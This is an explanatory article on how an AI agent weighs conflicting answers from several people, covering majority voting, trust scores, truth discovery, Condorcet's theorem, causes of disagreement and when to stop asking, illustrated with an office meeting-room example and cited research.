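# How an agent decides which human answer to believe when people disagree

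## Asking several people and getting different answers

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a room, sorting mail or steering a robot. Agents often lack a fact that a person nearby could supply, and they can ask for it. They can also ask for a label, which is an answer that the agent stores as correct for an item ("spam" for a message, "spiral" for a picture of a galaxy) and may learn from later. Any one person may be mistaken or out of date, so designers often have the agent ask several people the same question. When the answers conflict, the agent has to pick one to act on and decide whether to learn from it.

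*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of assistants that serve several people at once, includes a scheduling test in which the assistant must collect each participant's availability over several messages, track who has replied and reconcile conflicting constraints. Some of these conflicts arise without anyone making a mistake, as when one person can meet only on Tuesday and another only on Wednesday. But when people disagree about a question that has a single right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Kamar's *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, a review of AI systems that call on people for help, uses the term "consensus task" for collecting several people's assessments to find the true answer.

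### Ann, Ben and Cal

Suppose an office agent has to find a place for a meeting at three o'clock. The calendar entry for the small meeting room is ambiguous, so the agent asks three colleagues whether it is booked. Ann says it is booked, but Ben and Cal say it is free. On questions like this, Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time.

Two simple rules give opposite answers here. Under majority vote, the agent counts everyone equally and accepts the answer that most people gave. Two of the three people said the room is free, so the agent sends the team there. The other rule is to believe the person with the best record. That is Ann, so the agent treats the room as booked and looks elsewhere.

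Majority vote ignores how much more reliable Ann is, since she errs one time in ten while Ben and Cal err four times in ten, and trusting the best record ignores that two people, each better than a coin, have contradicted her. If Ann were right 999 times in 1,000, hardly anyone would let two people who are right 60% of the time overrule her. If all three were right 60% of the time, there would be no reason to side with Ann against the other two. The choice between the rules therefore depends on the size of the gap in accuracy and the number of people on each side, rather than on principle.

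Responders are the people who answer the agent's question, here Ann, Ben and Cal. A responder's accuracy is the share of their answers that are right, so Ann's is 0.9. Treating accuracy as one number per person is a simplification. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) describes the "one-coin" model behind it, in which a responder has the same probability of being right on every item, as if tossing a loaded coin each time. Real colleagues' accuracy varies with the question, and Ann may sit next to the small meeting room but know nothing about the one upstairs.

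The agent can't observe a responder's accuracy directly, so it uses a trust score, which is its current estimate of that accuracy. The estimate can be far off when it is based on few answers. Ben, whose accuracy is 0.6, will get three out of three questions right about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and an agent that had seen only those three answers could easily mistake him for the office expert.

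### What the agent can go on

An agent that gets different answers from several people can use three signals: how many people gave each answer, how often each person has been right before, and whether anyone later reports that the accepted answer was wrong. Each signal requires the agent to store quite different information.

Counting the answers requires the least information. The agent needs only the answers to the present question and enough about who gave them to avoid counting one person twice, so it can use this method on its first day, with people it has never met. But counting assumes that everyone who answers is equally reliable, which is false in the office. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) states this assumption when it describes majority vote as a baseline for newer methods.

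Counting also works much better when responders' errors are independent, meaning that one person being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong on the same question. If Ben and Cal both read the same out-of-date sheet on the meeting-room door, their two answers are roughly as informative as one. Track records do not solve this problem. Kamar notes that statistical models of worker quality can accurately correct individuals' independent mistakes, but may fail when something about the task pushes a whole population or subgroup toward the same wrong answer.

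To use past accuracy, the agent has to track how many of each responder's answers it has been able to check and how many of those were right. Checking is the hard part, since the agent asked people because it did not have the answer. It can test responders by including gold questions, whose right answers it already has. For example, the office agent could ask whether a room is booked on a day when it made the booking itself. The agent can also estimate accuracy without any known answers, using the pattern of agreement among responders, as the Dawid–Skene model does. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, dates that model to the late 1970s.

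A correction is later information, usually from a person, that an accepted answer was wrong. Suppose the agent accepts "free", the team walks in on somebody else's meeting, and the organiser complains. The complaint shows that Ann was right and that Ben and Cal were wrong, but if the agent stored only "room free at three", it can fix that entry and nothing else. To adjust its trust in the three responders, it needs a record of the question, each person's answer and the answer it accepted. To repair the damage, it also needs a record of what it did because of that answer.

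Corrections also miss some mistakes, because people complain only about the ones they run into. If the agent had believed Ann and sent the team elsewhere while the room stood empty, nobody may well have noticed. An agent that treats silence as confirmation will therefore overrate answers that lead to mistakes that are hard to see.

### Where the question came from

Researchers took up the problem at Agents that Learn from Human Teachers, a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held at Stanford University on March 23–25, 2009. Its goal, according to Bao, Bojars and colleagues (2009) in *Reports of the AAAI 2009 Spring Symposia*, was to investigate how software agents and robots could learn from real-time interaction with "an everyday human partner". *Automatic weight learning for multiple data sources when learning from demonstration* notes that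 most work on teaching robots by showing them a task had likewise used a single teacher, and presents an algorithm that learns from several teachers and accounts for differences in their reliability.

*Asking Questions and Developing Trust*, by Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey (listed in dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposium 2009*, 2009), compared algorithms for deciding whom to trust when many people give an agent conflicting answers. In the same proceedings, da Silva (2009), in *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators*, imagined a married couple, one an aggressive driver and the other a passive one, teaching a robot to drive their children to school. The robot keeps a credibility score for each parent. When a parent criticises a drive, the robot tries again. That parent's score rises by a fixed step if the next drive is at least as good on every measured count (crashes, journey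 time) and better on at least one, and falls if the drive gets worse.

This was a proposal without experiments, and its score tracks whether a person's feedback helps rather than whether it is accurate, because neither driving style is the correct one. Still, the office agent also needs to store a number for each person and raise or lower it based on later results.

By 2009 two other fields had independently met the same problem. One was crowd labelling, in which many people, often strangers online, label items for a computer system. Galaxy Zoo, for instance, asks volunteers to classify images of millions of celestial objects. Kamar describes a system called CrowdSynth that estimated the accuracy of individual Galaxy Zoo volunteers, combined their answers with automated image analysis, and decided for each image whether another opinion was worth requesting. It matched the original project's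 highest accuracy with only 47% of the workers.

The other field was truth discovery, which deals with conflicting sources of information, typically websites or databases. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) introduced the problem under the name "Veracity": given a large amount of conflicting information on many subjects, find the true facts. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, illustrate it with a web search for the height of Mount Everest. The top results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The first figure appeared most often, so a majority vote selects it, whereas Li and colleagues take the third, from Wikipedia, to be the truth. (They settled the matter by trusting a source, which is the very judgement that truth discovery tries to automate.)

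Truth discovery methods work without being told which sources are reliable. They rate a source as reliable if it often supplies true information, and they treat information as true if reliable sources support it. Because each judgment depends on the other, an algorithm gives every source a starting weight, works out the most likely answers, rescores the sources against those answers, and repeats until little changes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians.

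| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | three-way tie |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya |
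| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right about all six. In the Obama row, as in the office example, one good source disagrees with two poorer ones, and majority vote gets the answer wrong. Li and colleagues report that truth discovery returns Hawaii for Obama and Porbandar for Gandhi.

The simplest version of the loop fails on this example. It starts with equal weights and takes the majority answer for each of the five politicians who have one. Source 1 agrees with two of the five, Source 2 with four and Source 3 with four, so their scores are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. When those scores are used as weights in a second vote on Obama, Kenya gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and Hawaii gets 0.8. The wrong answer still wins, and further rounds change nothing. The false majority on Obama took a point from Source 2 and gave one to Source 3, which hides the difference in their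 accuracy. Getting to Hawaii requires a better way of turning scores into votes, or a better starting point than equal weights.

Li and colleagues also warn that methods that start by weighting all sources equally may depend on the majority of sources being good. In one information-extraction task they cite, 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of the 18 competing systems. One remedy they describe is to supply a few known truths at the start, and even a small set could improve the results. For an agent that asks people, these known truths are the answers to gold questions.

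### Acting on an answer and storing it

The office agent must use Ann, Ben and Cal's answers to make two separate decisions: what to do about the three o'clock meeting, and whether to store "free" or "booked" as a label. The decision about the meeting has a deadline, and a mistake causes one awkward moment in a doorway. The label can usually wait until someone has looked into the room. A mistake in the label lasts longer, because the agent may consult the stored answer next time instead of asking.

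A wrong label also corrupts the trust scores. Suppose the agent has checked ten answers from each responder and found nine of Ann's right and six each of Ben's and Cal's. Ann correctly says the room is booked, but the agent stores Ben and Cal's answer, "free", and scores everyone against it. Ann drops to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while Ben and Cal rise to 7 out of 11, or 64%. With the correct label, Ann would have 91% and the other two 55%. The gap between Ann and the others shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18 when it should have widened to 36, so the agent is more likely to side with Ben and Cal the next time they are wrong together.

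*MemDoctor* (2026) gives some idea of how long stored mistakes last in agents built from language models. The researchers altered facts in an agent's memory during a dialogue, and 80% of the altered facts were still there at the end. The alterations raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Without feedback, the model noticed nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly blamed the step where it wrote the answer, because the record it had cited appeared to support what it said. The test covered 20 scenes and one mid-sized model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other agents. The errors were also artificial, but a wrong answer from Ben would look much the same to the agent once stored.

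Stored mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that retrieve records of past tasks as examples to follow. A bad record leads the agent to do the current task badly, and the agent then stores that attempt and draws on it in later tasks. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) distinguishes two ways an early error reaches later turns of a conversation, through what the agent writes into memory and through the questions and feedback that follow. Memory typically contributed more. Repairing it helped more than repairing the questions and feedback alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining effect.

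An agent could store every answer it receives, with names and dates, and choose between them only when it needs to. This keeps the evidence needed for a later correction, but conflicting answers pile up, and the agent still has to sort them out when it uses them. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,613 questions about simulated workplace projects, where people had shared, corrected and revised information across documents, chats and figures. Even the strongest models struggled when the records conflicted or had changed over time.

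## Finding out why the answers differ

Before the office agent counts or weighs the answers, it should find out why Ann said the small meeting room was booked while Ben and Cal said it was free. An agent that relies on a majority vote or trust scores assumes that somebody made a mistake, which may be false. Suppose Ann took "booked" to mean that the calendar has an entry for three o'clock, and Ben and Cal took it to mean that people will be in the room. The calendar does have an entry, but the colleague who made it is away at a conference. All three answers are then right, and an agent that takes a vote and stores "free" counts a correct answer against Ann.

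Ambiguity is one of five common causes of disagreement. The people answering may also have seen different things (or the facts may have changed between their observations), they may want different things, one of them may have made a mistake, or one may be lying.

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Each answer is right under some reading | Rephrase and ask again |
| Different or outdated information | The answers fit together once the agent knows when and where each person looked | Ask when and how each person knows |
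| Different preferences | The same people take the same sides on similar questions and stand by their answers | Keep both answers, with names |
| Honest error | Dissent is scattered, and people change their answers when asked again | Aggregate the answers |
| Lying | One person's wrong answers keep favouring the same outcome | Exclude that person's answers |

The easiest check is to ask each person, "When did you last look, and how do you know?" If Ann read the calendar at nine and Ben walked past at half past two and saw someone clearing the room, the agent doesn't need a vote to choose between their answers. The follow-up is less useful for telling error, preference and lying apart, because a single wrong answer looks much the same whether Ben was careless or dishonest, and the differences show only over many questions.

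Low agreement alone is a poor guide to why people disagree. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures in language research, lists genuine ambiguity, inconsistent criteria and screen layout among the causes. It warns against treating low agreement as proof of bad data.

### How the question is worded

An agent causes some of the disagreement by asking its questions badly. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied this problem for robots in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, then tested the five features most common in earlier systems' questions: an admission of uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of context, the agent's predicted answer, and a request for feedback. In one study, people labelled data about their own activities. In the other,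 participants sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted, and the researchers compared their answers with the strangers' own reports.

In the email task, people can easily mistake a question of fact for one of preference. The right folder is the one the message's owner would choose. If the office agent asks Ben where Ann's invoice should go, he may truthfully say where he would file it himself. It is safer for the agent to ask him where Ann usually keeps her invoices.

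*Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post, describes two later experiments by Rosenthal's group with 48 residents of Pittsburgh. In one, a toy robot watched people build structures from children's blocks and asked for help identifying the pieces. In the other, a robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. The participants were under time pressure and could ignore the robot. They answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, though they did not seem to be aware that it was uncertain. The robot also had to put its question in context to get a correct answer. The same combination of information produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it beat the combination that specialists in human–robot interaction had picked as best. This is a reason for designers to test their wording on real responders before relying on it. Because the experiments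 involved only 48 people and two narrow tasks, they are better evidence that wording matters than of how much it matters.

The office agent could replace "Is the small room booked?" with "The calendar has an entry for the small meeting room at three today, but it may be out of date. I think the room is free, but I'm not sure. Will anyone be using it?" This version gives context, a prediction and an admission of uncertainty, and it removes the double meaning of "booked". If the agent asks several people, though, a wrong prediction could bias all their answers in the same direction, so an agent that plans to compare the answers might do better to leave the prediction out.

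### When there is no fact to find

Better wording can't settle a disagreement between people who want different things, like the two parents with different driving styles in da Silva's example. Suppose the office agent also controls the heating, and asks whether to set it to 19 or 22 degrees. Ann says 19, and Ben and Cal say 22. The agent could take a vote and store 22 as the correct answer, but Ann has not misread anything. If the agent asks every morning, she will be outvoted each time. Worse, each vote lowers her trust score just as a wrong label would, until the agent disregards her answers about room bookings too.

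On a question of fact, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be right, provided they do better than chance and make independent errors. The disagreement about the heating isn't a question of fact, so asking a hundred more colleagues would only give the agent a better estimate of which side is larger.

Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, describe an assumption under which a majority vote can find the correct answer. Their model, meant for choices such as whether a kidney exchange should favour younger patients, assumes that there is one correct rule and that each person holds a noisy copy of it. If each copy gives the correct verdict on any given case with probability at least ½ + θ, a majority of enough people recovers the rule. The number of people required grows in proportion to 1/θ², so halving θ quadruples it. Zhang and Conitzer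 leave open whether moral questions have a correct rule, and allow that it may be "merely a useful fiction". Assuming a correct rule does harm in the heating example, because it treats Ann's taste as error.

The same difficulty arises on a large scale when people rate the output of language models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared writing by models that reason before answering with writing by models that do not. Their agreement averaged 0.070 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One rater favoured the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them in only 36.7% of overall judgments. The study attributes this to raters weighing qualities differently, with some valuing a clear narrative and others emotional immediacy. It calls the pattern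 "suggestive", which seems right, because the two most extreme raters in any group will differ widely even if everyone is guessing.

Agreement is higher on some other tasks. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers dropped one rater who agreed less with the rest, the other five reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and another picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. The raters mostly disagreed about how much better an answer had to be to win, and clearer instructions might resolve some of those disagreements. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each model response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the responses.

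Developers train models on such judgments. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that the standard method implicitly treats different people's feedback as noisy measurements of a single true preference. A model trained that way learns what the largest group likes.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing explicitly whose answers count. Its test case was detecting toxic online comments. On average, more than a third of raters disagree with a verdict of "toxic", even after allowing for careless labels. The paper cites a toxicity task in which a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) once the evaluation properly counted the answers of people outside the majority.

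Jury learning trains a model to predict how each rater in the data would judge a new comment. The person running the system then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters from the data, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It repeats this with new draws and reports the median result, along with who dissented. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

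When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data implied. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same answer. The system also predicted the ordinary combined rating better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Someone still has to decide who belongs on the jury, and two moderators who choose different juries may get different verdicts on the same comment.

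Modelling every rater also takes a lot of data and computing. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) notes that one dataset has more than 1,400 raters, and that in another the number of items each rater labelled ranges from three to 4,800. Because three labels reveal little about a person's taste, the paper instead groups raters by how much they agree with one another, which requires only anonymous identifiers. *Judging with Confidence* avoids modelling individuals by training automatic raters to predict the whole distribution of human preferences, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. As Gordon and colleagues had already pointed out, a distribution alone shows how many people dissent but not who they are or why they dissent.

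For three colleagues, the office agent doesn't need any of these methods. It can store "Ann prefers 19; Ben and Cal prefer 22" and set the heating according to who is in the room.

### Careless answers that look like opinions

Some researchers think that attributing disagreement to differences in perspective can excuse sloppy work. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that people will disagree somewhat even on simple, seemingly objective tasks because of inattention, unclear instructions and mistakes. It calls this disagreement noise, which researchers can generally remove by correcting the errors or improving the task. On this view, disagreement is worth preserving only when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that both kinds of disagreement can occur in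 the same set of answers. A designer therefore can't decide once for a whole dataset whether to remove or preserve disagreement.

One way to tell slips from differences in values is to ask the same person again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of model responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person has a fixed preference on every pair but picks the other response with probability e. Two judgments match when both follow the preference or both depart from it, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.68 gives e = 0.2, so one judgment in five would go against the person's own preference. Two people with identical preferences and the same slip rate would also match only 68% of the time, and a researcher could easily mistake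 the other 32% for a difference in values. Real slips are less evenly spread, since the participants were less consistent when they had called one response only slightly better.

Retests can also suggest that people differ in stable ways. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a study in which people rated images of events, then rated them again five months later. Their new ratings correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.673 between different people. Stable personal differences would produce such a gap, though this one is modest.

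Which labels raters confuse can also help show why they disagree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. From the first batch to the last, raters most often disagreed over whether a text was negative or neutral. The study attributes this to the indirect way Setswana speakers express political criticism. In batches five to seven, agreement dropped because confusion rose between all pairs of labels at once. Ambiguity in the language would not suddenly make people mix up positive and negative, so the study attributes the drop to "autopilot" labelling and raters working at different times.

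Researchers can also ask raters why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), raters of toxic comments reviewed their own disagreements and classified each as an error, a subjective difference, or a case where both answers were correct and compatible. Their original answers matched on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they fixed the errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Raters may be more willing to call a mistake a difference in interpretation than to admit it, so the true share of errors could be higher.

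*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that separates disagreement between groups from answers that weren't given seriously, using only the raters' answers and backgrounds. Each group of raters can have its own correct answer to an item, and each rater has a probability θ of answering seriously. A serious rater gives the group's answer. Otherwise, the rater answers according to a personal habit that ignores the item. For example, someone with θ = 0.8 who otherwise says yes or no at random will give the group's answer 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). The model uses all the answers together to estimate each rater's θ and each group's correct answer to each item.

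Ivey and colleagues tested the new model on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five answers for each of 500 items. Its estimates of how seriously people answered correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one correct answer for everyone. As the groups' opinions diverged, MACE and the other standard methods got more of the minority's answers wrong. The simulation followed the same assumptions as the new model, which gave it an advantage. The model also needs many more answers per item when the minority is small. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five answers per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10%, even fifteen were too few.

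On real ratings, training on the model's cleaned-up answers improved predictions of how different groups judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness data, they found plenty of subjectivity that was unrelated to group. For example, some people called an encouraging remark offensive because it contained vulgar language. The disagreement there was probably real, but grouping people by age, race or education did not capture it.

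Carelessness explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in which more disagreement persisted than noise alone could explain, even as researchers collected more ratings. How much of the disagreement is noise depends on the task, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for checking. It separates, among other things, an item's difficulty, a rater's habitual leaning, and passing noise. It also includes a diagnostic for whether a single shared truth or a separate truth for each person fits a task better.

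### Memories that support no single answer

An agent can face the same problem after it has finished asking, when its stored records about one person conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases about 40 invented people. In 193 cases, a preference depends on context, as when the quickest way to reach someone varies with where he is working. In 121, a habit such as a sleep schedule keeps changing. In the other 227, sources conflict, such as a written insurance policy and a verbal exception to it. The user then makes an ordinary request that omits the detail needed to choose between the records.

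Since no answer is uniquely right, two language models graded each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the records. Yang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of them among today's strongest. Even when given every relevant record, the best model scored below 15 out of 20. All five did worst at asking for the missing information. They had the most trouble with cases where a person's habits kept changing. They recounted the person's history accurately but then gave fixed advice, as if the latest phase would last.

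An agent often doesn't see the whole conflict. When separate memory systems extracted the records from long dialogues, Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The other three often kept the topic but lost the context, date or source that explained why two records differed.

Yang and colleagues also tried simple rules. A majority vote among the records tied in 28.0% of the context cases, and in 71.5% the margin was at most one record, so one more record could create or break a tie. Taking the most recent record, or always preferring the same source, gave a definite answer every time, whether or not the evidence supported one. These rules could not score well because the grading rewards caution and follow-up questions, and Yang and colleagues do not present them as serious competitors.

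Their own method has the model choose an action before it writes a reply. It can commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask the user, verify with a source, defer, or suggest a trial that is easy to reverse. It should take the least cautious action the evidence justifies, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. The method improved the responses of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its confidence to the evidence better but covered less of what mattered to the decision, so its overall score hardly changed. The office agent could use the same list. It might verify the three o'clock booking by asking whoever made the calendar entry, and try the heating at 20 degrees for a week.

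## Counting agreement and checking that it is independent

Sometimes the follow-up questions don't explain the disagreement. Ann, Ben and Cal all understood the question, looked at about the same time and have no reason to lie, so somebody has made a mistake. The office agent can then take a majority vote. It collects one answer per person, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and accepts the answer given by the most people.

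On a yes/no question, an odd number of responders always produces a winner. An even number can tie, and if the agent breaks ties with a coin, asking two equally accurate people is no more accurate than asking one. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, independently. Both are right 49% of the time. They split 42% of the time, and the coin gets half of those cases right, so the total is 49% + 21% = 70%. The second answer improves accuracy only if the agent asks a third person when the first two disagree. It does help the agent judge how sure to be, because the two are right 84.5% of the time when they agree. When they split, the agent knows no more about which answer is right than before it asked.

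With more than two possible answers ("booked", "free", "closed for repairs"), the usual rule accepts the most common one, even if it gets less than half the votes. This can work even when each responder is right only 40% of the time, which would be worse than a coin flip on a yes/no question. If a hundred such people divide their mistakes evenly between the two wrong answers, the right answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong one about 30. The rule fails if most of the mistakes go to the same wrong answer, for example if "free" gets 50 votes and the correct answer, "booked", gets 40.

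*Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026), which covers several sites recommending the next experiment, includes a proof of when counting is the best possible rule. All sources must be equally accurate, every wrong answer equally likely, every option equally likely beforehand, and every mistake equally serious. Offices often break these conditions. If the small room is free nine times out of ten, and three people are each 60% accurate, two saying "booked" and one saying "free", then the "free" cancels one "booked". The remaining "booked" is too weak to outweigh the nine-to-one odds, and the room is still free about 86% of the time. The mistakes also differ in seriousness, since walking in on a meeting is worse than leaving a room empty.

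The agent needs to group free-text answers by meaning before it can count them. If it counts "free", "nobody in there" and "go ahead" as three different answers, it may choose a wrong answer that everyone who gave it happened to word the same way. Lin, Mausam and Weld point out in *Crowdsourcing Control* that people also give the same number in different units, and that some questions have several right answers (an executive may carry two mobile phones).

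Wrong free-text answers also cluster. If the agent asks for a chief executive's mobile number, people who search the web tend to return the company's main line. Lin and colleagues model this with a number θ that sets how often a mistaken person gives a new wrong answer. After N wrong answers, the next mistaken person gives a new one with probability θ/(N + θ), and otherwise repeats an existing one in proportion to how many people have already given it. If θ = 1 and the wrong answers so far are "43", "43" and "5", the next mistaken person says "43" half the time, "5" a quarter of the time and something new a quarter of the time. When θ is low and the question is hard, the agent can't tell the common wrong answer from the right answer to an easy question, and collecting more answers only makes it more confident in the wrong one.

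### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when to trust a majority. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each responder independently has the same probability p of choosing the right one. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group, and the agent would do best to ask only one person.

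For five people, the majority is right when five, four or three of them are right. The probability is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)². At p = 0.7 the three terms are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, give the general formula, which produces these figures:

| Accuracy of each person | 3 people | 5 people | 15 people |
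|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

The theorem has a short proof. When two people join an odd-sized group, they can change the result only if the group was one vote apart and both newcomers vote for the losing side. The odds that such a group was wrong rather than right are (1 − p) to p. The odds that two newcomers are both right rather than both wrong are p² to (1 − p)². Multiplying these ratios gives p to (1 − p), so the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one exactly when p is above one half.

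Ann, Ben and Cal differ in accuracy. If their errors are independent, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than Ben or Cal alone but well below Ann's 90%. Ipeirotis and colleagues work out when the majority of three people with evenly spaced accuracies beats the best of them. If the middle accuracy is 70%, the gap on each side must be under about nine percentage points. For example, if three people are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, so the agent should use their vote. With accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the majority is right 78.8% of the time, and the agent would do slightly better to believe the most accurate person, if it knew who that was.

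### How many people to ask

The benefit of asking a few more people depends on how accurate they are. Going from one person to three helps most when each is right about 79% of the time, and even then the gain is under ten percentage points. The gain is smaller when responders are excellent, because they make few errors to correct, and when they are barely better than chance, because a reliable majority then takes many people. Getting the majority right 95% of the time takes 15 people at 70% accuracy and about 65 at 60%. Asking 65 people about a meeting room is impractical, so when responders are weak, it is usually better to find someone who knows the answer.

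A fixed panel of five also wastes answers. Once three people agree, the other two can't change the result, so the agent can stop asking. If each person is right 70% of the time, stopping early lowers the average number of people asked from five to 3.9.

The agent can do better still by stopping once one answer leads by two. If each person is right 70% of the time, this rule is right 84.5% of the time and needs about 3.4 people on average, so it is more accurate than always asking five people and asks fewer on average. When responders are independent and equally accurate, opposing answers cancel and only the lead counts as evidence. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by 0.7/0.3. A 3–2 vote is therefore worth as much as one person's answer. Five-person panels end 3–2 44% of the time, while an agent that waits for a lead of two never acts on so little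 evidence.

When each person is right 90% of the time, always asking five people is slightly more accurate than the rule based on the lead (99.1% against 98.8%), but the lead rule needs only 2.4 people on average. However, the lead rule doesn't limit how many people the agent may have to ask. When each person is right 70% of the time, about 7% of questions would take more than six people. An agent with three colleagues therefore needs a cap, and it should record any question still unsettled at the cap as undecided.

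Whether to keep asking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each answer is 70% accurate, relying on one gives a 30% chance of error. Asking until one answer leads by two cuts this to 15.5%, but means interrupting 2.4 more people on average. That is worthwhile if a mistake does more harm than about 17 interruptions. Walking in on somebody's job interview might do that much harm, but picking a slightly worse table for lunch would not.

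LazySusan, a program Lin and colleagues built for free-text questions, makes this kind of calculation after each answer. It estimates how likely each answer is to be right, projects the effect of getting a few more, and asks again only if the expected improvement is worth the cost. The researchers tested it on 134 maths questions like those in American college entrance tests, with a penalty of 100 for a mistake and a cost of 1 per answer. It got one question wrong, using 5.2 answers per question. A majority vote of up to seven people got six wrong and used 5.5 answers per question.

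One question was to find the largest odd factor of 860, which is 215. Four of the first seven people said 43, so the majority vote chose 43. LazySusan's records showed that the first three people to say 43 had done poorly on earlier questions, so it kept asking. After 14 answers, 215 led six to five. LazySusan needed twice as many people as the majority vote, and the track records were a large part of why it got the right answer.

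### A second opinion or a new question

An agent that collects labels to learn from can also choose whether to ask next for a second opinion on an old item or a first opinion on a new one. Suppose the office agent is learning to recognise urgent emails and can ask its colleagues 300 questions. It could get one label each for 300 emails, or three each for 100.

Ipeirotis and colleagues simulated this choice by taking data with known labels and flipping some of them at random. In a dataset about edible and poisonous mushrooms, relabelling 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones when each label was right 60% of the time. When labels were right 80% of the time and the agent had only 50 examples, labelling new ones worked better, because repeated labelling soon made the 50 labels nearly perfect. Relabelling also looks better when new items take a lot of work to prepare, such as emails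 that somebody must first find, clean and format.

These experiments also cover how to choose which items get extra labels. Ipeirotis and colleagues estimate the probability that an item's current majority is wrong. If nothing is known about the responders beyond their answers, this probability is about 6% after a 3–0 vote, 31% after 2–1, and almost zero after 600–400. Adding labels where the probability is highest improved the data much faster than spreading them evenly. Choosing the items with the most mixed answers wastes effort, because some of those items are already practically settled. If people are right 60% of the time, for example, a 600–400 vote for "urgent" leaves almost no doubt, while a 3–0 vote still does.

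When labels were only 60% accurate, training on both answers, weighted by their votes, also helped. At 80% accuracy, this made no difference.

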